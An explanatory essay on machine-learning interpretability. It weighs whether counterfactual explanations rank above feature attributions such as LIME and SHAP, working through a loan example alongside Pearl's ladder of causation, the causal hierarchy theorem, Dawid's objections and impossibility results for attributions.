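# Counterfactual explanations as the highest rung of interpretability: the argument and its critics

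## Counterfactual explanations and feature attributions

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision states what would have had to differ in the input for the decision to come out differently. For example, if a lender refused a loan, the explanation might be that the lender would have granted it had the applicant earned £10,000 more. Interpretability researchers, who try to make the outputs of complicated models understandable to people, also produce other kinds of explanation. The most popular of these is the feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each input feature contributed to the output. Some researchers rank counterfactual explanations above feature attributions, usually because counterfactual questions are at the top of the ladder of causation, a ranking of causal questions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

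### A loan decision

A model, for present purposes, is a function. It takes features, meaning the recorded facts about a case, and returns a score. Suppose a lender records two features of each applicant, yearly income and savings, both in units of £10,000, and computes:

score = 2 × income + savings

The lender approves anyone who scores at or above the threshold of 10. The applicant has income 3 and savings 2, so she scores 8 and the lender refuses her.

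In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) insist on distinguishing a model's score from the decision based on it, which are easy to confuse. A model may estimate the probability that someone will default, but refusing credit is different from predicting a default. A lender might knowingly lend to a risky applicant if the interest rate were high enough.

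Now plot every possible applicant on graph paper, with income along the bottom and savings up the side. The applicants who score exactly 10 form a straight line, running from income 5 with no savings to savings of 10 with no income. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision switches. (Put a neural network with hundreds of features in place of the sum, and the boundary becomes a crumpled surface that nobody can draw. It still exists, and a refused applicant is still on the wrong side of it.)

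More than one change would reverse the refusal. If income rises from 3 to 4 and savings stay at 2, the score is 8 + 2 = 10. If savings rise from 2 to 4 and income stays at 3, the score is 6 + 4 = 10. Both are counterfactual explanations of the refusal, as are income 3.5 with savings 3 and every other point on the line where the score is 10.

### Feature attributions

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, distinguish global attributions, which describe a model as a whole, from local ones, which explain its output for one case. The lender's coefficients, 2 and 1, are a global attribution. The obvious candidate for a local attribution is each coefficient times its feature's value. Income then contributes 6 and savings 2, which add up to the score of 8.

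Multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value is the obvious way to calculate attributions, but the result here is a little odd, because income and savings both get positive numbers even though the lender said no. As Chen and colleagues point out, this method implicitly compares each feature with a value of zero, and this applicant looks rather good next to someone with no income and no savings.

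Most models in current use have no short list of coefficients to read off. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed a method called LIME that produces one for an individual prediction. LIME makes many altered copies of the case in question by removing parts at random, such as words from a text or patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple model to the results, typically a linear one with only a few non-zero coefficients, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

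The simple model only has to match the complicated one near the case being explained, and may be badly wrong further away. If the complicated model is highly nonlinear even close to that case, there may be no faithful linear fit, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge.

In the loan example, the score is linear in income and savings. If the average applicant has income 4 and savings 3, that applicant scores 11. Switching a feature off means setting it to the average applicant's value, so there are four possible copies of our applicant. The score is 11 with both features off, 9 with only her own income on, 10 with only her own savings on, and 8 with both on. A linear model fits all four scores exactly by starting at 11 and subtracting 2 when her income is on and 1 when her savings are on.

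Shapley values give the same two numbers by a different route. They come from game theory, where the problem is to divide a payoff among people who earned it jointly. Chen and colleagues describe a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. To find what one employee deserves, look at how much profit rises when that employee joins a group already at work, and average this rise over all the groups the employee might join. The weights in the average are such that every order of arrival counts equally. If $D$ is the full set of employees and $v(S)$ the profit when only the group $S$ is present, employee $i$ receives

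$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

In a model, features correspond to employees and the score to profit. An "absent" feature takes its value from a baseline case, here the average applicant. From the average score of 11, adding the refused applicant's income lowers the score to 9, a change of −2. Adding her savings then lowers it to 8, a change of −1. In the other order, savings lower the score from 11 to 10 and income lowers it from 10 to 8. Either way, income contributes −2 and savings −1.

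Averaging over orders matters only when features interact. Fernández-Loría and colleagues work through an example with three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, all present, and a score of A + B + 10AC + 10BC. A adds 1 to the score if it comes before C and 11 if it comes after, because 10 of those points require C. Over the six possible orders, A averages 6, as does B. C adds 20 when it comes last, 10 when it comes second and nothing when it comes first, for an average of 10. The three averages sum to 22, which is the score.

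Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave a reason to use this average rather than another. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, they showed that LIME and five other methods all share one form, a starting value plus one contribution per feature. They then proved that, within this form, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions add up to the model's output. A missing feature contributes nothing. If the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever else is present, that feature's contribution does not fall. LIME with its usual settings violates at least one of these conditions. Lundberg and Lee called their own version SHAP. For linear models, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value, which gives 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 for income and 1 × (2 − 3) = −1 for savings.

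The proof is less reassuring than it sounds, because it settles how to share out a difference and not which difference to share out. Somebody still has to pick the baseline, and the numbers follow the pick:

| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | Income contributes | Savings contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No income, no savings | 0 | +6 | +2 |
| Average: income 4, savings 3 | 11 | −2 | −1 |
| Barely approved: income 4, savings 2 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
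| Barely approved: income 3, savings 4 | 10 | 0 | −2 |

All four rows are correct Shapley values for the same applicant and the same model. Chen and colleagues give a worse case, in which a model uses height, weight and gender, the baseline is all zeros, and the person is male. Gender contributes nothing to his score if "male" is coded as 0, but contributes −10 if "male" is coded as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model. An average baseline removes that discrepancy but compares him with an imaginary person who is half male and half female, so practitioners commonly average the attributions over many baselines instead of using one.

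### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) defined counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Such an explanation states that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that if those variables had had other values, and all other variables had remained constant, the model would have returned score p′. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000.

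Wachter and colleagues derive this form from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they would stop believing it were it false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this test: if a person would not believe p were q false, then q explains their belief in p. For example, someone might trust a colleague for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, though it has no bearing on whether the colleague deserves it. The same holds for a model's output. "With income 4 you would have been approved" describes what the lender's formula returns, and it stays true even if income is a poor guide to who repays.

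An ideal explanation, on this account, changes the values as little as possible, so that it describes the "closest possible world" in which the decision is different. This idea draws on the work of the philosopher David Lewis. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) counts "if A were true, C would be true" as true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A and without C, or, trivially, when A is impossible. His book on the subject opens with the example "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over", which means roughly that kangaroos topple over in a world where they have no tails and everything else is as much like the actual world as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) credits Robert Stalnaker with developing the approach at about the same time, and cites an earlier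 statement of it by William Todd from 1964.

Lewis judged the closeness of worlds by their overall similarity, balancing one respect against another, and thought some vagueness in the balance was unavoidable and proper. However, the everyday notion of similarity doesn't work here. Kment (2006), in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, considers the claim that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear catastrophe. The claim seems true, but a naive count of similarities would make it false, because a world where the signal fails in the wire is much more like ours than one devastated by nuclear war.

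Wachter and colleagues use Lewis's picture but avoid most of these difficulties. Lewis starts from an altered fact and asks what would follow, whereas they start from the outcome the person wanted and look for the nearest input that produces it. Their "worlds" are just rows of feature values, so closeness can be a numerical distance between rows, and a computer can search for the nearest row on the right side of the boundary. Choosing the distance still requires judgement. Measured in pounds, income 4 is the closer of the two counterfactuals for the refused applicant, because it requires £10,000 and the savings route requires £20,000. A distance that allowed for savings varying more than incomes across applicants could reverse the order. Wachter and colleagues offer a sensible first choice of distance but do not claim that it is right everywhere, and they suggest that several different counterfactuals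 will often be more informative than the single closest one.

Wachter and colleagues also say that their method is closer to Pearl's "mini-surgeries" than to Lewis's "miracles". On Lewis's account, as Kment explains it, the closest world in which Nixon presses the button matches ours until shortly before he presses it, when a tiny breach of natural law, such as a few extra neurons firing, leads him towards it. Surgery is cruder because one sets the variable by hand. In the loan example, one replaces the 3 with a 4 and runs the formula again, without having to say how the applicant came to earn more or whether a person who earned more would also have saved more. The stipulation that "all other variables had remained constant" rules out the second question. Wachter and colleagues count it as an advantage that the method needs no knowledge of the world's causal structure.

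In 2014, Martens and Provost had already proposed a similar definition in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*. They defined an explanation of a document's classification as a minimal set of words such that removing all of them changes the class. Their main application was advertising, where companies want to keep their ads off objectionable pages and someone has to justify each blocked page. For one page classified as adult content, the explanation was a set of six words, including "enter", "adult" and "welcome". The surprising word "welcome" made sense because adult sites often open with a notice that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

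Wachter and colleagues thought this procedure hard to extend beyond deleting words. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, Provost among them, replied that it extends readily if, instead of deleting a word, one replaces a feature's value with a chosen one, such as the average. An explanation is then a set of features whose replacement changes the decision, with no smaller set inside it that does the same. In the loan example, using the average applicant's values, replacing income gives 10 and an approval. Replacing savings gives 6 + 3 = 9, still a refusal. Replacing both gives 11, but income alone was enough, so the pair does not qualify. Income is therefore the only explanation, and the counterfactual with savings of 4 has disappeared because average savings are only 3. The choice of what to compare the applicant with affects the answer even between these two definitions, much as it did for Shapley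 values.

### What the explanations are for

Wachter and colleagues wrote with European data protection law in mind, and from the standpoint of the person affected by a decision. They wanted an explanation to help that person understand the decision, provide grounds for contesting it, and show what could change to bring a better result in future. The refused applicant learns that the lender's decision depended on her present level of income. If the lender has £30,000 on file but her payslips show £40,000, she can contest the error. If the file is correct, she knows what income to aim for, provided that the lender keeps the same model. The lender does not have to disclose its formula for any of this. Wachter and colleagues regard that as a merit, because lenders want to protect trade secrets and few applicants could make use of the inner workings of a large model.

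They doubt that local approximations such as LIME can help a layperson as much as counterfactual explanations can. These approximations require a trade-off between accuracy, ease of understanding and the range of cases covered. In their tests, the approximations gave widely varying estimates of a variable's importance, even when the model had only one variable.

But Ribeiro and colleagues were writing for a different reader, someone deciding whether to trust a model at all. In one of their examples, a classifier told messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. An engineer who sees this knows not to trust the 94% figure.

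The refused applicant's position differs from the engineer's. If the lender tells her only that income counted for −2 and savings for −1, she learns how far each pulled her below the average applicant, but not whether a higher income would be enough or whether she would need more savings too. Fernández-Loría and colleagues raise this complaint about importance weights in credit decisions. If the lender instead tells her only that an income of £40,000 would have got her the loan, she learns that a higher income would have been enough, but not how she compares with other applicants or how much her savings mattered. This leaves open whether the counterfactual explanation is better and, if so, whether it gives a deeper kind of causal knowledge, as its place on Pearl's ladder would suggest, or is merely more convenient for somebody who wants a loan.

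## Pearl's ladder of causation and the argument for ranking counterfactuals highest

The ladder of causation sorts questions into three rungs by the kind of information needed to answer them. Pearl (2018) illustrates the rungs with everyday examples in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*.

The bottom rung, association, concerns what seeing one thing implies about another. For example, a shop can learn from its sales records alone that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The answer to such a question has the form $P(y \mid x)$, the probability that a variable $Y$ has the value $y$ in cases where a variable $X$ has the value $x$.

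The second rung, intervention, concerns what would happen if someone changed something. A shop that wants to know how doubling a price would affect sales can't rely on what it sold when the price was last that high, because customers may have been stocking up during a shortage. Pearl writes the probability of an outcome under an intervention as $P(y \mid do(x))$, where $do(x)$ means that somebody sets $X$ to $x$ rather than just observing that value. Researchers estimate such quantities with randomised experiments.

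The top rung, counterfactuals, concerns a case that has already turned out one way. Did the aspirin stop this headache, or would it have gone anyway? Would Kennedy be alive had Oswald not shot him? Pearl writes these questions as $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that $Y$ would have been $y$ had $X$ been $x$, given that $X$ was in fact $x'$ and $Y$ was in fact $y'$. Experiments alone don't settle them, because nobody can go back and withhold a drug from people who have already taken it.

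### Three answers for one applicant

A structural causal model can supply all three kinds of answer. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as having four parts. The first two are background variables, which depend on factors outside the model, and the variables that the model accounts for. The third is a set of functions, each of which gives the value of one of the latter variables from its causes and from background variables. The fourth is a probability distribution that describes how the background variables vary across the population. To represent an intervention, one replaces a variable's function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged.

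In the loan example so far, income and savings were two numbers in a file, and anyone could edit one without touching the other. In real life, people who earn more tend to save more. Suppose that

savings = 0.5 × income + U

where U is a background variable standing for everything else that affects savings, such as rent, debts and gifts from parents. The lender's score is still 2 × income + savings, with a threshold of 10 and all amounts in units of £10,000.

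What income would have got the refused applicant her loan? Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, sets out Pearl's three-step procedure for questions like this:

1. Abduction: infer the background factors from what actually happened. Her income is 3 and her savings are 2, so 2 = 0.5 × 3 + U, which gives U = 0.5.
2. Action: set income to a new value, ignoring whatever would normally have determined it.
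3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on income, keeping the same U. With an income of 3.8, her savings would have been 0.5 × 3.8 + 0.5 = 2.4, and her score 2 × 3.8 + 2.4 = 10.

An income of 3.8 would therefore have been enough. If several values of the background factors fit the facts, one averages over them, giving each value $u$ the probability it has in light of those facts:

$$P(y_x \mid x', y') = \sum_u P(u \mid x', y')\, P(y_x \mid u)$$

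Only one value of U fits this applicant, so there is nothing to average.

The earlier figure of 4 is a counterfactual about the model, because it holds her savings at 2 and concerns only what the lender's formula returns for an edited input. The figure of 3.8 is a counterfactual about the world, because it takes into account the extra money she would have saved from a higher income.

Suppose that U averages 1 across all applicants, and that we set everyone's income to 3.6. Average savings would be 0.5 × 3.6 + 1 = 2.8, and the average score would be 7.2 + 2.8 = 10. This second-rung answer would mislead our applicant, because her own U is only 0.5. With an income of 3.6, she would have savings of 2.3 and a score of 9.5, and the lender would still refuse her.

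The first rung gives yet another number if income and U are related. For example, people from rich families might tend to earn more and also get more gifts. Applicants who actually earn 3.6 are below the average income of 4, so their U might average only 0.8. Their average score would then be 7.2 + 2.6 = 9.8.

| Rung | Question about an income of 3.6 | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | What do applicants who earn 3.6 score on average? | $P(y \mid x)$ | 9.8 |
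| Intervention | What would applicants score on average if everyone earned 3.6? | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | 10 |
| Counterfactual | What would this applicant have scored had she earned 3.6? | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | 9.5 |

Different rungs can lead to opposite conclusions. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary drug that helps people with a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mostly to people with a certain symptom, which only resistant people have. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't, so it looks very effective. Yet only 25% would survive if doctors gave it to everyone, and 40% would survive if they gave it to nobody. A third-rung question is how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug. Only about 2% would have, so the doctors were right not to prescribe it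 to them.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Researchers who have the full structural causal model can calculate the answer to any of these questions. They rarely have it, though. They usually have observational data, and perhaps some experimental data, and want to know which rungs' questions they can answer with it.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from a lower rung are almost never enough to answer every question on a higher one, a result they call the causal hierarchy theorem. A rung "collapses" into the one below it if every structural causal model that agrees with the true model about everything on the lower rung also agrees with it about everything on the higher rung. Lower-rung data would then be enough to answer every question on both. They showed that collapse has probability zero for a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models.

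One of their examples shows how experiments can leave a third-rung question open. Suppose a randomised trial finds that half of the treated patients survive, and so do half of the untreated ones. One patient took the treatment and died, and the question is whether that patient would have lived without it. Perhaps the treatment does nothing, and half of all patients die whether or not they take it, in which case this patient would have died anyway. Or perhaps it saves half of all patients and kills the other half, in which case it killed this one. A trial of any size would give the same result either way, as would ordinary records of who took the treatment and who survived.

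The theorem allows exceptions. If $Y$ copies $X$, with no background factors in between, then experiments on $X$ are enough to answer every counterfactual question as well. A trained model is also typically a fixed function of its input, which complicates the use of the theorem in interpretability. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that causal inference is still possible under the theorem. Much of the field consists of finding assumptions that, added to the data, are enough to answer a question on a higher rung. In the trial, it would be enough to assume that the treatment never kills anyone. Since the survival rates are equal, the treatment then could not save anyone either, so the patient would have died regardless.

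### From questions to explanations

Karim, Mishra and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, drew on Pearl's ladder to distinguish statistical, causal interventional and counterfactual interpretability. They thought researchers were defining the field by its tools, which is like defining astrophysics as the use of spectroscopes, and proposed to define it by its questions instead. Asking which features are most important is statistical. Asking how the output changes if one forces a feature to take a value never observed in the data is interventional, and asking how the output would have changed had some feature not occurred is counterfactual. They also sketched, but did not test, a way of working up through the levels, from features that correlate with an outcome, to those that cause it, to structural equations for the causes.

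Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020) surveyed the field in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* and listed the same three levels under the same names. They called counterfactual interpretability the highest level and wrote that traditional methods, including LIME and SHAP, mainly address the statistical level. They credited Pearl's 2018 paper with both the levels and the claim that counterfactual explanations are the way to reach the highest one.

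But Pearl's paper ranks kinds of question and the classes of information needed to answer them, not levels of interpretability. It mentions "explainable AI" once, in a list of research programmes that deal with machines failing when conditions change. Pearl was writing about what a learning machine can work out about the world, not how well people can understand the machine. In fairness to Moraffah and colleagues, his table does put "Why?" on the third rung, and he says that the hierarchy explains why purely statistical systems cannot reason about explanations. A ranking of explanations is not far from this, but it comes from Karim and colleagues rather than Pearl.

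Karimi (2026) goes further in *Position*, arguing that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". Karimi sorts explanation methods by whether they address the data ("What?"), the model ("How?") or a particular decision ("Why (not)?"), and matches these categories to the three rungs. Each category has two questions. Karimi counts an answer as accurate and complete if it is exactly what the true structural causal model implies. Karimi then argues that knowing the true causal model is sufficient for answering all six questions, and necessary because anyone working from a different one will get at least one answer wrong.

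These results depend heavily on how Karimi sets up the problem. If the true model defines the right answers, it is hardly surprising that having it is enough to find them. The necessity result follows directly from the assumption that any two different models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. Karimi denies that this is a tautology and compares the true model to the best possible classifier in statistics, which is useful as a standard even though hardly anyone ever has it. That seems a fair way to set a target, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that the target is the right one. It also gives little support for ranking counterfactuals highest, since on Karimi's account feature attributions need the true causal model just as much as counterfactual explanations do.

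### The argument in four premises

None of these papers sets out the case for ranking counterfactual explanations above feature attributions step by step. It seems to need four premises:

1. The rungs of the ladder form a strict hierarchy.
2. Feature attributions answer lower-rung questions.
3. Counterfactual explanations answer third-rung questions.
4. An explanation that answers a higher-rung question is better.

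Premises 2 and 3 are claims about what the methods compute, and both are open to doubt. Moraffah and colleagues put attributions mainly on the first rung, whereas Karimi's scheme puts them on the second. Our applicant needed an income of 4 according to the usual kind of counterfactual explanation, but 3.8 according to the three-step procedure.

Premise 1 is well supported, provided that a structural causal model can describe the situation. All three rungs are then well defined, and the causal hierarchy theorem shows that the answers on a lower rung almost always leave some questions on a higher rung unsettled. However, the theorem compares whole rungs. Someone who knew every third-rung answer about loan applicants would also know every answer on the two rungs below, which is why Pearl puts counterfactuals at the top and calls that level the most powerful. An explanation gives only one of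 those answers, or a few. Our applicant may know that she would have got the loan with an income of 3.8, but she can't deduce from this what the average applicant would score with an income of 3.6, or even whether people with higher incomes usually save more. So an individual explanation does not contain the lower rungs in the way that the whole third rung does.

Premise 4 is harder to defend. Shpitser and Pearl (2008) write in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* that each level of the hierarchy "requires more detailed information than the one below". This ranks the levels by how much information they require, and an answer that requires a lot of information isn't necessarily useful. Working out what the applicant would have scored had she been born in another century would require a great deal of information, but nobody would offer her the result as an explanation.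 The engineer in the previous section, who found that a classifier relied on the words "Posting" and "Host", didn't need a third-rung answer to stop trusting it. Karimi concedes much of this, writing that correlational explanations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, and that how much causal grounding an explanation needs depends on what the person wants it for.

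A defender of the ranking could restrict premise 4 to people who want to know why a particular decision went as it did. A third-rung answer does seem to be the right kind for them, but it may still be a bad one, because it rests on assumptions that we cannot fully check with data from the lower rungs.

### Dawid's objection

In 2000 the statistician Philip Dawid argued that these assumptions are a reason to do causal inference without counterfactuals wherever possible. Pearl quotes the core of this argument and replies to it in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (2000). "By definition, we can never observe such [counterfactual] quantities," Dawid wrote, adding that we cannot test our assumptions about them either, though our conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He proposed a rule that if no observation can distinguish two models, they should lead to the same inferences.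 The two accounts of the treatment that leaves half of patients alive break this rule, because they fit the same data but explain the patient's death differently.

The figure of 3.8 has the same weakness, because it assumes that the applicant's U would have stayed at 0.5 had she earned more. Suppose instead that the savings equation holds only up to an income of 3.5, and that above that, savings equal 0.5 × income + (2 − U). Then people who save unusually little on a low income save unusually much on a higher one. With an income of 3.6, our applicant would have had savings of 1.8 + 1.5 = 3.3 and a score of 10.5, so the lender would have approved her. If U is spread symmetrically around its average of 1, an experimenter who assigned incomes at random would see the same distribution of savings at every income under either equation. If U is also unrelated to income, ordinary records would look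 the same too. The second equation is contrived, but we can reject it only by using common sense about how people save, because no amount of this kind of data on incomes and savings would rule it out.

Dawid also disliked the determinism of structural causal models, in which a person's background factors fix how that person would respond to every treatment. He called this fatalistic. Pearl answered that it looks fatalistic only if the background factors are taken to be the person's identity. The factors are meant to include everything that might affect the response, even things that happen after the treatment, and the randomness comes from our ignorance of them.

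Pearl replied that Dawid had overstated the problem of testability. We can use Ohm's law to work out what the voltage across a resistor would have been had the current been different, and nobody regards the law as untestable metaphysics. Data can also refute some counterfactual assumptions. For example, comparing experimental data with ordinary records can sometimes show that a treatment must have harmed somebody. But this test can also miss the harm completely. In the trial example, a treatment that kills half of all patients and saves the rest yields exactly the same experimental data and records as one that does nothing.

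Pearl also argued that bad assumptions do no harm if the conclusions resting on them have no practical consequences, and that any practical consequences will put the assumptions to the test. For example, Pearl reads the claim that aspirin cured someone's headache as a prediction about that person's next headache. One could test this prediction by following many people through many headaches to see whether those whom aspirin seemed to help once benefit more than average the next time.

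This reply works well for headaches, as long as people's constitutions stay much the same from one headache to the next. It works less well for events that happen only once. Suppose a court has to decide whether the treatment killed the patient in the trial example. The verdict matters to the hospital and the family, but later events may not show whether it was correct. A loan applicant's case is somewhere in between, because she can earn more and apply again, but her rent and debts will probably have changed by then.

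Pearl's broader complaint was that Dawid's rule would forbid too much, and he compared it to banning division to stop people from dividing by zero. He thought scientists should be free to use whatever concepts help them, but should then check whether the data can answer their particular question. This is a reasonable defence of counterfactuals as a tool for theorists. It is a weaker defence of using a counterfactual to explain a decision to someone, because that person usually cannot do this check.

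The two sides have moved closer on some matters. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, describes Dawid's later framework for causal inference as compatible in many respects with causal graphs, the diagrams that Pearl's followers use to record which variables affect which. But they disagree as much as ever about the third rung. Pearl and others have proposed choosing a patient's treatment partly on the basis of what would have happened under the treatment not given. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this "dangerously misguided". In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid raises the same concern about the idea that we need counterfactuals to understand whether algorithms are fair. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts Dawid's criticism that Pearl's account makes unwarranted assumptions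 about the world, but gives counterfactuals a different meaning to suit probabilistic causal models that Pearl's account does not cover.

Dawid has never rejected counterfactuals altogether. Dawid (2014) distinguishes the effects of causes, such as whether aspirin will help a headache, from the causes of effects, such as whether it was aspirin that helped. He thinks the effects of causes can be studied without counterfactuals. For the causes of effects, some form of counterfactual logic appears unavoidable, though he thinks people underestimate the difficulties. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2016), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, say much the same about court cases, where answers are typically sensitive to arbitrary and untestable assumptions.

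An applicant who asks why she was refused is asking about the cause of an effect. If the lender tells her that an income of £38,000 would have been enough, it relies on its savings equation being right about her in particular. A lender with good experimental data could tell her, much more safely, that if every applicant earned £36,000 the average score would be at the threshold, but that wouldn't explain her own refusal.

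## What counterfactuals show that feature attributions leave out

Many researchers prefer counterfactual explanations for reasons unrelated to Pearl's ladder. In *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) write that counterfactuals directly describe actions a person could take, whereas people often misunderstand importance scores, which rest on "debatable, sometimes opaque definitions of importance". Fernández-Loría and colleagues criticize importance weights in more detail.

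### Three rules with the same weights

They define a counterfactual explanation as a minimal set of features that changes the decision when replaced with reference values. In the examples that follow, replacing a feature means removing it.

Their score A + B + 10AC + 10BC, with all three yes-or-no features present, gave Shapley values of 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. If the system approves any case that scores at least 1, C never affects the decision, even though it has the largest Shapley value. C adds to the score only when A or B is present, and either of those is enough for approval by itself.

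One can avoid this problem by calculating Shapley values for the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The rule is then simply "A or B". Whichever of the two arrives first secures the approval, so each gets 0.5, and C gets nothing. However, Fernández-Loría and colleagues found two quite different rules with exactly the same values:

| The system approves cases with | Shapley values of A, B and C | Counterfactual explanations |
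|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A, B} |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A}; {B} |
| all three features, or just A, or just B | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A}; {B}; {C} |

Under "A or B", a case must lose both features to be refused, while under "A and B" losing either is enough. C is irrelevant to both rules, but in the bottom row the system refuses a case that has A and B without C. In that row, adding C last turns a refusal into an approval, adding it second turns an approval into a refusal, and adding it first changes nothing. These effects cancel out, so C gets a weight of 0 even though losing it would reverse the decision.

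Different rules can also produce the same list of counterfactual explanations. Suppose the system approves only cases with all three features. Losing any one of them reverses the approval, so the explanations are {A}, {B} and {C}, just as in the bottom row of the table. But the Shapley values are now 1/3 each, so they distinguish the two rules when the counterfactuals do not. Both kinds of explanation lose information about the rule, but the counterfactuals keep what matters to someone who wants to know what would reverse this particular decision.

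### Loans, adverts and letters

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found similar patterns in real data. They took 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest from the peer lending platform Lending Club and used 70% of them to train a logistic regression that predicts default from 12 features. They then simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 23%.

SHAP identified the same most important features for two of the refused applicants, with loan size at the top, but their counterfactual explanations were very different. One applicant had six explanations. A smaller loan would have been enough for approval, but a higher income would have helped only in combination with another change, such as a longer credit history. The other applicant had 15 explanations, including one with income alone. The only explanation the two applicants shared was the loan amount by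 itself.

For the applicant with 15 explanations, they also considered the case where only the loan amount and income could change. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and changing either would have secured the loan. They then made the lender stricter by lowering its threshold by 2.5 percentage points. Now the applicant had to change both, but the weights were still 0.5 each. Again, the weights don't distinguish "A and B" from "A or B", so an applicant relying on them could change only one feature, reapply, and be rejected.

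But these results depend on the reference values. Fernández-Loría and colleagues had replaced each feature with its average. When they instead used the value they would expect for an otherwise similar applicant who was approved, both lists shrank to the same single explanation, that the applicant's income was about $33,000 too low. Loan size dropped out because similar people had been approved for similar amounts. So the contrast between six explanations and 15 came partly from comparing both applicants with the average borrower. They see the choice of reference values as a way to tailor explanations to their audience, which is fair, though one could tailor Shapley values in the same way.

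Another study simulated an advertiser that looks for people over 50 by the Facebook pages they Like. One of the people it picked was 34. SHAP estimates its values from a random sample of feature combinations, so its rankings varied between runs. Only Paul McCartney's page was among the three most important in all five. A counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and found that the advertiser would not have picked this person without the Paul McCartney Like. This advantage is more practical than principled, because the instability comes from sampling and went away for this person with eight times as many samples. The model was also a logistic regression, so exact Shapley values for its log-odds would have needed no sampling.

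Their last study is closer to the example in which C's effects cancel out. A charity sends letters to the households with the highest expected donations, which it calculates by multiplying one model's prediction of the chance of a donation by another's prediction of its size. For one household, the average size of past gifts was part of all six counterfactual explanations of why the charity sent a letter, even though its negative weight in the model of donation size suggests that it counted against sending one.

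### How a model behaves near a case

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result than the cases above, one that applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model just adds together a separate function of each feature, a feature's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the case.

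Suppose that somebody wants to use such an attribution to work out whether a small rise in income would raise or lower an applicant's score. Let the specificity of their test be the probability that they correctly recognise a model in which it raises the score, and the sensitivity be the probability that they correctly recognise one in which it lowers the score, each for the least favourable model. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then however they read the attribution,

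$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which is already as good as this allows.

The reason is easiest to see in a model that uses only income. Completeness then requires income's contribution to be the score at the applicant's income minus the score at the baseline. If the score is 8 at an income of 3 and 10 at the baseline of 4, the contribution is −2. The score might rise steadily between those incomes, or it might fall to 7 at 3.5 before rising to 10, in which case a small raise would lower the applicant's score. The contribution is −2 in both cases. The general proof is similar. It keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes its behaviour farther away to give the attribution any chosen value.

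This is a worst-case result, and attributions may work better on trained models than on the ones in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

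The test for raising a feature somewhat understated how useful SHAP is, because it treated a more positive contribution as a sign that raising the feature helps. Our loan applicant's income contributes −2 because it is below average, even though earning more would help her. A reader who knows the baseline can allow for this and get the right answer from SHAP on simple models like the lender's. The theorem still applies to such a reader when the model is complicated.

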